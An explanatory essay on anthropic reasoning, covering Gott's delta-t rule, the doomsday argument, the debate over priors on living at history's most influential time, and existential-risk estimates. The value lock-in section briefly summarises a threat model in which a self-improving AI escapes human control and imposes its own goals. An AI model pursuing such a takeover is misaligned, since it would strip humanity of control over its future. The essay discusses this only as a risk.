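# The Copernican principle and the claim that we live at the hinge of history

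## What is the Copernican principle, and who says that our time is an exception to it?

The Copernican principle, or mediocrity principle, is the assumption that our position in space, in time or among observers is not special unless there is evidence that it is. It is named after Nicolaus Copernicus, the sixteenth-century astronomer who argued that the Earth goes round the Sun and so is not at the centre of the universe. Later astronomers found that the Sun is an ordinary star in an ordinary galaxy. Since the 1980s several philosophers have claimed that people alive today, or in the next few centuries, live at the most important time in human history, which would make our time an exception to the principle.

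The principle has been useful in astronomy. Early in the twentieth century, Edwin Hubble observed about the same number of galaxies receding from us in every direction, as if our galaxy were at the centre of an explosion. Astronomers concluded that observers in every galaxy must see the same thing. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1997) retells the episode in *A grim reckoning* and explains why such reasoning works. Only a few of the places where an intelligent observer could be are special, so any given observer is probably not in one of them.

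Gott then applied the same reasoning to moments. Only a few of the moments in a long existence are close to its beginning or end, so an observer who arrives at no particular moment will probably miss them. Gott used this to derive a formula for how long things last. Counting people instead of moments gives different odds, because most people live in centuries when the population is high. The philosopher Toby Ord gave figures that show how much this matters in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so a moment picked at random from its past has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling in the latest century. But about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so a person picked at random has a 1 in 20 chance of being one of us.

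### Reasoning as a random observer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this way of thinking into an explicit rule, the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some set, called your reference class. If *m* of the *n* observers in the class have some property, then before you learn anything more about yourself, the probability that you have it is *m*/*n*. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot should start by assigning a probability of 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000, to being among the 100 funniest people in the country.

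It is much less obvious whom to count in the case of history than in the case of Scots. The class could contain only people who have lived so far, or also everyone still to come, and it could include intelligent machines if people ever build them. The choice can change the answer by many orders of magnitude, and no observation can show which choice is right.

The figure of 1 in 54,000 is a prior, the probability of a claim before one takes the evidence into account. The probability afterwards is the posterior. What carries one to the other is the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

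posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose our Scot holds a comedy prize that half of the 100 funniest people hold, along with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. The Bayes factor is 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000. This raises the odds that the Scot is in the top 100 from about 1 to 54,000 to about 5,000 to 54,000, a probability of roughly 8.5%. A head count gives the same result, since 50 of the funniest people and about 540 others hold the prize. The prize is excellent evidence, but the Scot is still probably not in the top 100. By comparison, MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive".

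The Copernican principle supplies only a prior probability that our time is exceptional, so someone can accept the principle and still believe that it is, but they need evidence. MacAskill argues that the prior is so low that this evidence would have to be extraordinary.

### Parfit's hinge of history

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit claimed three times that our time is exceptional. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the part of moral theory about future generations is the most important, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015 he said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, he argued, only we could give rise to a civilisation that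 fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and this may be the most critical period in the history of the universe.

The period Parfit meant by "the next few centuries" began with the discoveries of the last two hundred years, which have made the world change faster than ever before. People will soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If we act wisely, the period will end when our descendants can live elsewhere in the galaxy. Until then, everyone lives on one planet, and a single mistake could end humanity.

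On Parfit's view, this period matters so much because of the size of the future that follows it. His view therefore depends on something like longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future are one of the main things that determine what we should do. If humanity were certain to die out in a thousand years whatever anyone did, surviving the next two hundred would still be good, but it would be hard to call those two centuries the hinge of history.

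Parfit mostly did not argue for the claim. MacAskill remarks that in his written work Parfit "simply asserts" it while discussing other topics. Parfit did give one argument in his 2015 talk. He said that various things could end human history soon, probably not nuclear war, but a really large asteroid could. We therefore need to settle other worlds, and the danger will be less critical once we have spread out. This is a weak argument about danger, because large asteroids have threatened our species for all of its 2,000 centuries and threaten this century no more than earlier ones. People now know about asteroids and might do something about them, but that is a change in our powers. The case for the claim therefore has to rest on those powers and the new dangers that come with them.

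Gott had anticipated this appeal to modern discoveries. In 1997 he wrote that some readers would think space travel, genetic engineering and computers put us in a special position. He replied that people make discoveries, so crowded centuries are full of them, and most people live in crowded centuries. An ordinary observer should therefore expect to be surrounded by exciting inventions. Gott added that if some discovery of our age were going to guarantee a billion-year future, a billion years of observers would come after it, and you would more likely be one of them. I think Gott is right that rapid discovery is poor evidence of a unique position. His point about later observers is much more contentious, because it is closely related to the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that the total number of humans will be smaller than we would otherwise expect.

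Gott nevertheless agreed with Parfit about what to do. He too thought that a species on one planet was in danger, and he wanted a colony on Mars as soon as possible.

### The time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan gave a fuller account of why the danger should peak about now. He described a progression that might be common to many worlds. Life begins, intelligence evolves, and intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and learn that this knowledge can both save and take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and pass safely through this "time of perils", while others perish. In the version that MacAskill and others discuss, the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall if we survive the period, either because wisdom catches up with technology or because people have spread to other planets.

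Sagan's story conflicts slightly less with the Copernican principle because it does not make humanity a special civilisation, as any technological species would go through the same passage. Our place within our own history would still be special, since most people in a long-lived civilisation would live after the passage.

The argument depends as much on the claim that the risk will fall as on the claim that it is high. MacAskill points out that if the risk stays high indefinitely, we can't expect a long future, and we lose much of the reason for caring so intensely about extinction. If the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century may be more important than ours. And a high risk that nobody can reduce would give nobody a reason to act.

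Ord took up Sagan's idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and dated the start of the period to the arrival of nuclear weapons. As Andreas Mogensen summarises the claim in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), these weapons raised human-made risks to our survival above natural ones for the first time. There is good evidence that the natural risk is low. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The true natural risk must be far lower, and Ord thinks it can't be much above 1 in 10,000 per century.

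Nobody has a comparable record for human-made risks. In 2020 Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, meaning either extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse. People often confuse existential catastrophe with extinction. For example, a May 2026 speech on the website of the Australian Treasury (2026) gave Ord's one in six as the odds that our species dies out completely.

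If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten more centuries and less than 3% of lasting twenty. That is why Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the precipice could last only "a handful of centuries". The period would end either because people reduced the risk or because a catastrophe occurred.

Well over half of Ord's one in six comes from AI, in a form that did not yet exist when he wrote. He put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at 1 in 10, from pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Nuclear weapons mark the start of the precipice, but they add almost nothing to the total, and Ord knew of no scientifically established way that a war with present arsenals could lead to extinction. He reached the 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying two judgements: a 50% chance that people create something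 more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Both are a careful person's best guesses, and nobody could have measured either as a frequency.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord went through the four risks again. He declined to give new numbers, saying that the old ones were rounded and none had "moved that far". He judged that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. On AI, he counted the race between the largest technology companies as bad and the new interest from governments as good.

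Ord's later writing is more about when transformative AI will arrive. *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, gives 2038 as his median year for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which implies a chance of about 90% within a century, compared with the 50% he gave in 2020 for a somewhat different threshold. Keeping the other factor at 20% would raise the result from 10% to 18%. But there is no particular reason to keep it fixed, and in 2024 Ord thought the shift to language models had brought some good news as well as bad, since these systems learn a great deal about human values from what people have written.

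Ord is no longer unusual in giving a figure of this size. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Elon Musk has put the risk from AI as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates do not all refer to the same outcome, so averaging them would be misleading.

### Value lock-in

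A century could settle everything that follows through extinction or through value lock-in, an event after which some agents' values control the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates the lock-in view chiefly with Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They expect that people will build an AI able to improve its own intelligence, that each improvement will make the next one easier, and that within perhaps days or weeks the system could be more intelligent than all of humanity together. It could then do as it liked with us and with every resource in reach. Its own goals would shape the future unless its makers had managed to give it human values. On this view, nearly everything important happens within a few decades, which makes the present a much sharper exception than if the danger were spread over several centuries. Ord told Wiblin (2026)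 in July that self-improving AI probably won't set off such an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible enough to favour a moratorium on superintelligence.

### How long, and how influential

People have used the Copernican principle against these views in two ways. Gott used it to estimate how long humanity will last, deriving limits on what is still to come from our age as a species or from the number of people who have lived. MacAskill used it to ask how likely our time is to rank among the most influential. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then rather than investing it.

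Gott asks how long humanity will last and MacAskill asks whether we live at the most influential time, and these are separate questions, though the answer to the first affects the answer to the second. A species could last ten million years and have had its most influential century in the Stone Age. It could also be about to be destroyed by an asteroid that no one alive can deflect. MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people, which can be true only if humanity survives. Mogensen objects that Parfit had in mind a time when survival is in doubt. If Gott is right that a very long future is improbable, there will probably be fewer people to compare us with, and it would be less of a coincidence if we were among the most influential. There would probably also be much less future for anyone to influence.

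## Does the principle tell us how long humanity will last?

Gott's method turns the age of a thing into a range for its remaining life. He calls it the delta-t argument, and it takes only a few lines. Suppose something lasts for a total time *T*, and you come across it at a moment with nothing special about it. Its age at that moment, *t*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*, and its future is *T* − *t*. For the future to be at least *Y* times as long as the past, *T* − *t* must be at least *Yt*, which means that *t* can be at most *T*/(1 + *Y*). Since every age up to *T* is equally likely, the chance of this is

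P(future ≥ *Y* × past) = 1/(1 + *Y*)

The result does not depend on the total *T*, so you seem to need no knowledge of how long such things usually last. Setting *Y* = 39 gives a 1/40, or 2.5%, chance that the future is more than 39 times as long as the past. Setting *Y* = 1/39 gives a 39/40, or 97.5%, chance that it is more than 1/39 as long. Subtracting the first chance from the second leaves a 95% chance that the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

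Gott first reasoned this way in 1969, as a tourist at the Berlin Wall. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) reprints his account. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott thought there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence. If he was, it would stand for between a third of its current age and three times that age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. This was a single success at even odds, and Gott might never have told the story if the prediction had failed.

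Gott applied the 95% version to our species in 1993. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so by this calculation it should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He repeated the result in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), where he finds it sobering that the range fits the record of other species: mammal species last two million years on average, *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million and the Neanderthals 300,000. But the top of his range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so a species' lifespan would be unlikely to fall outside it.

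The rule also gives our species only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending within the next century, a less gloomy estimate than its reputation suggests. The chance is much higher if one counts births instead of years, which Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, says people must do to reason as random observers. He assumes 60 billion births so far, which gives a 95% range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births to come. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year. Humanity would then have a 75% chance of ending within 1,200 years and a 20% chance of ending within a century, the latter about 400 times the figure from counting years.

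### Gott's tests

Gott tested his rule on plays and musicals. On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his paper, he looked up all 44 then open on and off Broadway and rang each theatre to ask how long the show had been running. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the rule's 95% limits, and the other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol*, which had been open for 7 days, ran for 10 more, and *Cats*, which had been open for 3,885, ran for another 2,663.

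He also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power on that day. Of the 312 cases he counted as decided, the rule was right in 295 and wrong in 17, a success rate of 94.55%. He assumed that nobody still in office would stay past the age of 100.

These results support the rule as a statement about a mixed sample, but they are much less informative about any one member of it. Gott reports that the rule should succeed for about 96% of all the people alive in 1993. He applies it to himself as well. He was 46.3 years old, so the rule predicted that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. Predictions like this rarely fail, but their ranges are too wide to be useful for purposes such as pricing a pension.

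Gott accepts that more information gives better predictions. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the paper came out, and the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Using the records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the rules on terms and elections, with the past rates of death and resignation, narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. He served 2,795 more. Gott defends using the rule alone for humanity on the grounds that we have no such records for other intelligent species.

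### Caves and the six old dogs

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the delta-t argument goes wrong once you learn the age of the thing in question. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he agrees that the formula holds when you know something is in progress but not how old it is. The formula can't predict anything in that case, because you have no age to multiply by 39. Once you know the age, the prediction depends on your prior over durations, which the formula ignores.

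His reasoning is easy to follow in steps. Let *w*(*T*) be your prior for the total duration.

1. Things that last longer are more likely to be in progress when you arrive. Finding one in progress therefore multiplies *w*(*T*) by *T*.
2. If the total is *T*, each possible age has probability density 1/*T*. Learning the age therefore multiplies by 1/*T*.
3. The two factors cancel. You are left with your original prior, minus all the durations shorter than the age you observed.

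So assuming that your moment is not special does not change the prediction. Gott's formula holds at every age only if the prior chance of lasting at least a time *T* is proportional to 1/*T*, which requires *w*(*T*) to be proportional to 1/*T*².

Gott defends a prior proportional to 1/*T*, which is equivalent to this despite the apparent contradiction. His prior describes something already known to exist, so it includes the extra factor of *T* from the first step. It gives a duration of one to ten years the same probability as one of a million to ten million years. Caves and Gott disagree about how often anyone knows too little about the time scale to do better than this. Caves accepts the rule for cases where you can't identify any time scale at all, while Gott says he uses the prior because he doesn't know the scale, even where there is one.

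In an example from Caves, kidnappers put you in a room with a timer that releases poison gas after 30 minutes, and you wake to find that it has been running for 20. Gott's rule gives you a two in three chance of at least 10 more minutes, but you have exactly 10.

In December 1999 Caves offered Gott a bet on how long some dogs would live. He had collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department at the University of New Mexico, and six were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each of the six that it would not, at two to one in Gott's favour, which gave Gott an expected profit of $3,000 by his own rule. Gott said that he didn't do bets. By mid-2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

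Gott replied that the formula applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, and that he expected it to be right for at least 22 of them. He said it should not be applied to the oldest or the youngest, because these are "special by definition". This fairly describes what his argument supports, but it concedes a lot. Anyone who knows a dog's age and roughly how long dogs live can tell whether the dog is special in this sense, and should stop using the formula if it is.

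Nobody knows whether 200,000 years is old or young for an intelligent species, so Gott's argument suits humanity better than it suited the dogs. But we know other things about humanity besides its age. Bostrom asks us to imagine belonging to a gang that has loaded explosives into a truck and will blow up Stonehenge tonight. It would be silly for us to forecast the monument's future from its age. People who know about nuclear weapons, or about plans to settle other planets, are in a similar position when they forecast humanity's future. The range of 5,100 years to 7.8 million years is reasonable only for someone who knows the age of our species and almost nothing else about it.

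### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument avoids this criticism by starting from an explicit prior. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print from 1989. It uses our birth rank, which is the number of people born before us plus one. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) takes this rank to be about 100 billion.

Suppose, as Olum (2000) does in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, that the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under the self-sampling assumption, you are equally likely to be any of them, so your chance of having your exact birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is smaller and 1 in 200 trillion if it is larger. This gives a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of the smaller total. If you initially gave the smaller total a probability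 of 1%, its odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%.

Your exact birth rank does not matter, as long as it is below 200 billion. With more than two possibilities, you divide the probability of each total large enough to include you by the size of that total, then rescale the results so they sum to one. Leslie stressed that the argument shifts probabilities and does not predict the outcome. Someone who began by giving the smaller of the two totals a one in a million chance would end by giving it about one in a thousand.

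The mathematics is the same as for drawing balls from an urn. If an urn contains either ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number 7, you should be almost certain that it contains ten. People dispute whether being born is like being drawn from an urn when a ball was going to be drawn anyway.

### Should your own existence count as evidence?

If more people ever live, there are more chances for you to be one of them. The self-indication assumption makes this into a rule, under which your own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Dennis Dieks first raised the idea against the doomsday argument in 1992. In the example above it multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000 before you consider your birth rank:

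- The prior odds of the smaller total to the larger are 1 to 99.
- After taking your existence into account, they are 1 to 99,000.
- After taking your birth rank into account, they are 1 to 99 again.

The cancellation is exact whatever the two totals are. Caves's treatment of durations has the same cancellation, with lengths of time in place of numbers of people.

Olum defends the assumption with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Leslie and Bostrom would put the probability of heads at 50% before you learn this and 99% after. Olum would put the probability of tails at 99% before, because far more people exist in that case, and 50% after.

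He then compares two experiments with volunteers. If the experimenter picks people at random from a large pool, being picked is evidence for tails, and Olum's answer is right. If she has promised you a room whichever way the coin lands, Leslie and Bostrom are right. Olum argues that creation must be like the random draw, since a promise to you would treat you differently from most of the thousand. The argument seems strong, but it depends on thinking of merely possible people as a pool from which the real ones come, and some philosophers will not accept this.

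Bostrom's best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the field to two equally well-supported theories of the universe, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the assumption already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. If they ran it and got a result a million times more probable on the first theory, the philosopher would still favour the second by a million to one. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, considers the assumption ad hoc and finds no compelling reason to accept it.

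But rejecting the self-indication assumption also causes problems, as Adelstein (2024) argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*. In one example, a bomb will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 out of the numbers from 1 to 50. Otherwise, humanity will survive and its total population will be a thousand times larger. The chance of a 47 is 2%, but a believer in the doomsday argument should raise this to about 95% before anyone has switched the generator on. Adelstein thinks this is absurd, and that the presumptuous philosopher is much easier to accept.

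In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose full indexical conditioning as a way to avoid the presumptuous philosopher while keeping the doomsday shift. Under this method, the description of an observer, Alice, includes everything she remembers. The probability of her evidence is the chance that someone with exactly those memories exists, multiplied by the chance that she is the one selected from all the observers who exist.

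In a universe with *M* observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is proportional to *M*, and the chance of selecting her is 1/*M*. *M* cancels when these are multiplied, so her existence gives her no reason to prefer the more crowded universe. In the doomsday case, her memories include her birth rank, so only one position in the human sequence could be hers. A larger total number of humans, *N*, then gives her no more chances to exist, and the 1/*N* chance of selecting her does not cancel.

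Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class does no harm as long as the class is large enough for the question. Alice can reason about *Homo sapiens* or the whole genus *Homo*, and in each case the likelihood falls as 1/*N* for the group she is asking about. They call the effect on very large totals mild, but in the worked case above it is the same factor of 1,000 that turned 1% into 91%, and it makes the 47 just as likely as before. The proposal's assumptions are clear, but someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would reject the separate selection step, and the framework gives them little reason to change their mind.

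Simpson tries to make the doomsday argument work even if the self-indication assumption is true. He supposes that there are many civilisations of different sizes. The assumption favours a universe with more observers, but it does not determine whether they live in a few huge civilisations or many small ones. For a fixed total, many small ones would contain more people with a birth rank like ours, so our rank favours them. He derives Gott's rule, counted in births, and a risk of about 0.2% a year for the coming century, or roughly 18% over the whole century.

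The weak point is the fixed total, which requires there to be more civilisations if they tend to die young. It is hard to see why intelligence would evolve on more planets if it didn't last long. If the number of civilisations does not depend on how long they last, the self-indication assumption cancels the shift here too.

### Importance in place of birth rank

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) holds that the original doomsday argument fails but a related one succeeds. The related argument replaces birth rank with importance. A person's importance is roughly the largest expected difference that any action open to them would make to the value of human history, whether or not they take that action.

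Suppose Parfit and Sagan are right about our time, and the 10 billion people who live through the dangerous period are the most important who will ever live. If humanity dies out soon, after 100 billion people, they are the most important 10%. If it survives and 100 trillion people live, they are the top 0.01%. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be among them in the first case. Someone who gave early extinction a 5% chance should therefore raise that chance to about 98%.

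Mogensen argues that the self-indication assumption does not also cancel the evidence from your importance, because its boost to the larger total has already been cancelled by the fact that you are here now. You know this fact before you know your birth rank. Exactly one person occupies your place and time whether or not humanity survives, so a random person is 1,000 times more likely to be that person if the total is 1,000 times smaller. Your birth rank then adds nothing, because being here now already implies that you were born before anyone who will exist only if humanity survives. But being here now does not imply that you are important, so Mogensen concludes that your importance is new evidence.

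This last step has a problem. Being here now puts you among the first 100 billion people. By Mogensen's own figures, 10 billion of them are highly important whether or not humanity survives. The chance that you are one of them is 10% in both cases, so finding out that you are should not change the odds that humanity survives, even if you couldn't have deduced it from what you already knew. The self-indication assumption therefore seems to cancel his argument, which remains a problem mainly for people who reject that assumption.

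Mogensen offers them a way out that the original argument lacks. We could be less important than we think. Perhaps nothing that you or I do about these risks makes any difference, because institutions are slow and the world is complicated. We would then be living at a dangerous time without being able to do much about it, and people with as little influence as ours could be common in a long future. Supposing instead that the danger will continue at its present level does not help, because humanity would then still be unlikely to last long.

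Mogensen leans towards this conclusion, though he says he does not know which is right. It is easier to accept than a 98% chance of extinction, and we can judge our own importance less reliably than we can estimate how many people have been born. But accepting it would mean giving up much of what Parfit meant by his claim, that people alive now can do an unusual amount to influence the long-run future.

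## How improbable is it, before any evidence, that we live at the most influential time?

MacAskill compares times by their influentialness, or how much good people can do by spending resources directly then, to help decide whether philanthropists should spend their money now or invest it for later. Longtermists seem to have a strong reason to wait. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries loses almost none of the future, and money earning 5% a year after inflation would grow about 17,000-fold over that period. Even if its return were only one percentage point above the growth of the world economy, its share of that economy would grow sevenfold. One reply is that today's opportunities are unusually good, and that people with far more money won't be able to match them later.

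Influentialness depends on what people could do, given what they know. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they never tried. A hunter-gatherer whose choices settled the future of the species, but who had no way of knowing it, would not have been influential in this sense. Influentialness is also measured per unit of resources, so a century can matter more in total while each person in it can do less. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example that the twentieth century may have mattered more overall than the seventeenth, but a single altruist might have achieved more in the seventeenth because only a fifth as many people were alive.

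### The base rate

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the very most influential of an astronomical number of people, which he suggests could mean in the top million. This is a stronger claim than Parfit's. Parfit wrote about the next few centuries, but MacAskill asks about people alive today, because if the decisive moment were a hundred years away, we would still have a reason to invest. Parfit also did not say that humanity would survive, though MacAskill thinks he would have accepted that if we get through the next few centuries, we will turn out to have been among the most influential of trillions upon trillions of people.

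The number of future people could be very large. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and even a billion people per century would add up to 10,000 trillion over that time. If our descendants also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be about a trillion trillion.

Under the self-sampling assumption, your prior probability of being among the million most influential people is a million divided by the total number of people who ever live. If that total is a trillion trillion, the probability is one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. If it is only a hundred trillion, the probability is one in a hundred million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery. MacAskill also accepts the self-indication assumption, but it doesn't change these figures because they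 take the total as given.

### Ord's reply

In his 2019 post, MacAskill set the prior by counting centuries instead of people. He supposed that civilisation had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, and so a prior of 1 in a million that ours is the most influential. Considering only the first tenth of those centuries as candidates raised the prior to 1 in 100,000. Ord agreed in the comments that the available evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior that low, but he thought it was the wrong prior.

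MacAskill spread the probability of being the most influential time evenly over all times up to an end point. Ord argued that when time runs on indefinitely, the probability should be lower for times further in the future. Some events that would make a century pivotal, such as human extinction or one group locking in its values, can also happen only once. Even if every century has the same chance of such an event when it hasn't already happened, an early century is more likely to be the decisive one, because the event may happen before later centuries begin.

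Suppose that each century has the same chance of such an event, but you have no idea what the chance is and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then says that after *n* centuries without the event,

P(event in the next century) = 1/(*n* + 2)

After our species' first 2,000 centuries, the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord slightly prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1. After *n* centuries, it gives a chance of 1/(2*n* + 2), or 1 in 4,002 for this century.

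These figures are far above 1 in 100,000, and they rise further if one measures history by the number of people who have lived rather than by years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so Ord treats the coming century as a twentieth of history so far, rather than a two-thousandth. This gives a prior of about 1 in 20 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 40 under the Jeffreys prior.

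Ord remarked that Gott's version of the doomsday argument leads to the same kind of prior. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that another *m* periods pass without the event is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *n* is large, this is almost exactly 1/(1 + *m*/*n*), which is Gott's formula with *Y* = *m*/*n*. If *Y* is 1/20, the chance that the event comes before history grows by a twentieth is 1 − 1/1.05, or 1 in 21.

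Ord's 1 in 20 is still a rough figure. It counts only people who are already alive, whereas Bostrom's 20% chance of humanity ending within a century comes from comparing 15 billion future births with 60 billion past ones.

### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person who ever lived, using this rule, would have to be 50% sure that they were the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of people would follow.

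The chances also fail to add up. Suppose there will be exactly three people. The first has a chance of 1/2 of being the most influential. The second has a chance of 1/3 if the first was not, and the third has a chance of 1/4 if neither of the others was. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

But one of the three has to be the most influential, so the total should be 1.

Both objections succeed against using the rule for superlatives, but not against using it for events such as extinction, which may never happen. The missing quarter is then the chance that the event has not happened by the time the third person dies. Ord replied along these lines that he would use the rule only if the size of the population was radically unknown, or if the event could happen only once. He was assigning a prior to the claim that a pivotal event happens this century, whereas MacAskill was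 assigning one to the claim that we are the most influential people.

MacAskill's objection about the start date is harder to answer. Laplace's rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 5 if the count starts at the Industrial Revolution, but about 1 in 2 million if it starts with the first mammals. Ord pointed out that the start date matters less if one counts lives, because the human population was tiny for so long. That helps when choosing between early dates, but a count from 1750 would still give a much higher figure than a count from the first *Homo sapiens*.

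Ord also argued that someone who can't decide between the two priors should mix them, and that the result would be much closer to his. For example, giving 10% weight to his 1 in 20 and 90% to 1 in 100,000 gives about 1 in 200. MacAskill replied that the long wait so far should count against Ord's prior. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event was only 1 in 2,001. If you had started with 10% weight on the rule and 90% on a prior that made such a wait nearly certain, the rule's weight would now be about 1 in 18,000. Ord accepted that choosing the weights at the beginning might be better, and that this would reduce or even eliminate the effect of mixing.

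So Ord did not establish the figure of 1 in 20, which he had offered mainly as an illustration. His more general point, that the prior should fall with time, holds up better. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations should get more weight, though he thought Ord's prior gave them far too much. Carl Shulman, another commenter, gave two reasons for the fall. Later populations will probably be much larger, which leaves each person with a smaller share of the influence, and an earlier lock-in or extinction may have left nothing for later people to decide. MacAskill replied that these factors don't matter if people can't yet influence the long run at all. If nobody can do so until they have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential time will come late, when the population is large.

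### The chance of an early end

Ord's strongest objection was that an even prior implies an implausibly low chance of extinction this century. If humanity died out this century, it would not be surprising for this century to have been the most influential. A prior that gives this century almost no chance of being the most influential must therefore give extinction this century almost no chance too. On the 2019 post's numbers, civilisation would need an extinction risk of about one in a billion per century to have a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years at constant risk. Ord's upper limit for natural risks alone is about 100,000 times higher.

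In March 2020 MacAskill added a correction to the post. The prior of 1/*n* is conditional on civilisation lasting for *n* centuries, and he meant to test the claim that ours is both the most influential century and one with an enormous future ahead of it. This answers Ord's objection, but the corrected argument gives no reason to think that humanity will survive this century.

William Kiely had shown in the same discussion how much the possibility of early extinction affects the prior. He asked how likely this century is to be the most influential of those that remain. If this century is the last, the probability is 1. If two centuries remain, including this one, it is 1/2, and if three remain, it is 1/3. The prior is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each number of remaining centuries is. With a 1% risk of extinction per century and a limit of 1,000 centuries, Kiely's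 method gives 4.65%. With a 10% risk this century and no further risk until the thousandth, it gives 10.09%, while dividing one by the expected number of centuries gives about 0.1%.

Mogensen later made the same correction to the version that counts people. Let *N* be the number of people living now or in the future, in millions. If you knew that *N* was *n*, your chance of being in the top million would be 1/*n*. Since you don't know *N*, you have to average over its possible values:

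P(top million) = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

This is not the same as 1/E(*N*), one divided by the expected population. The two come far apart when both a very small and a very large population are reasonably likely. In Mogensen's example there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. Suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people will live:

| Future | Probability | Chance of being in the top million | Contribution to the prior |
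|---|---|---|---|
| The present generation is the last | 10% | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
| A trillion trillion people live | 90% | 1 in a million trillion | About 1 in 1.1 million trillion |

The prior is therefore about 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure. The long future contributes less than one part in ten trillion of this prior. Even if that future held only a hundred trillion people, it would contribute less than 0.1%.

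Most of the remaining improbability comes from comparing a person with others alive today, not from when we live. The 1 in 7,700 is the chance that a random living person is in the top million, and many people have ordinary evidence about whether they are. MacAskill notes that a poor farmer in the Central African Republic could not use the opportunities that might make our time influential. For generations rather than individuals, the prior that ours is the most influential of those that remain is at least 10%, because there is a 10% chance that it is the only one left.

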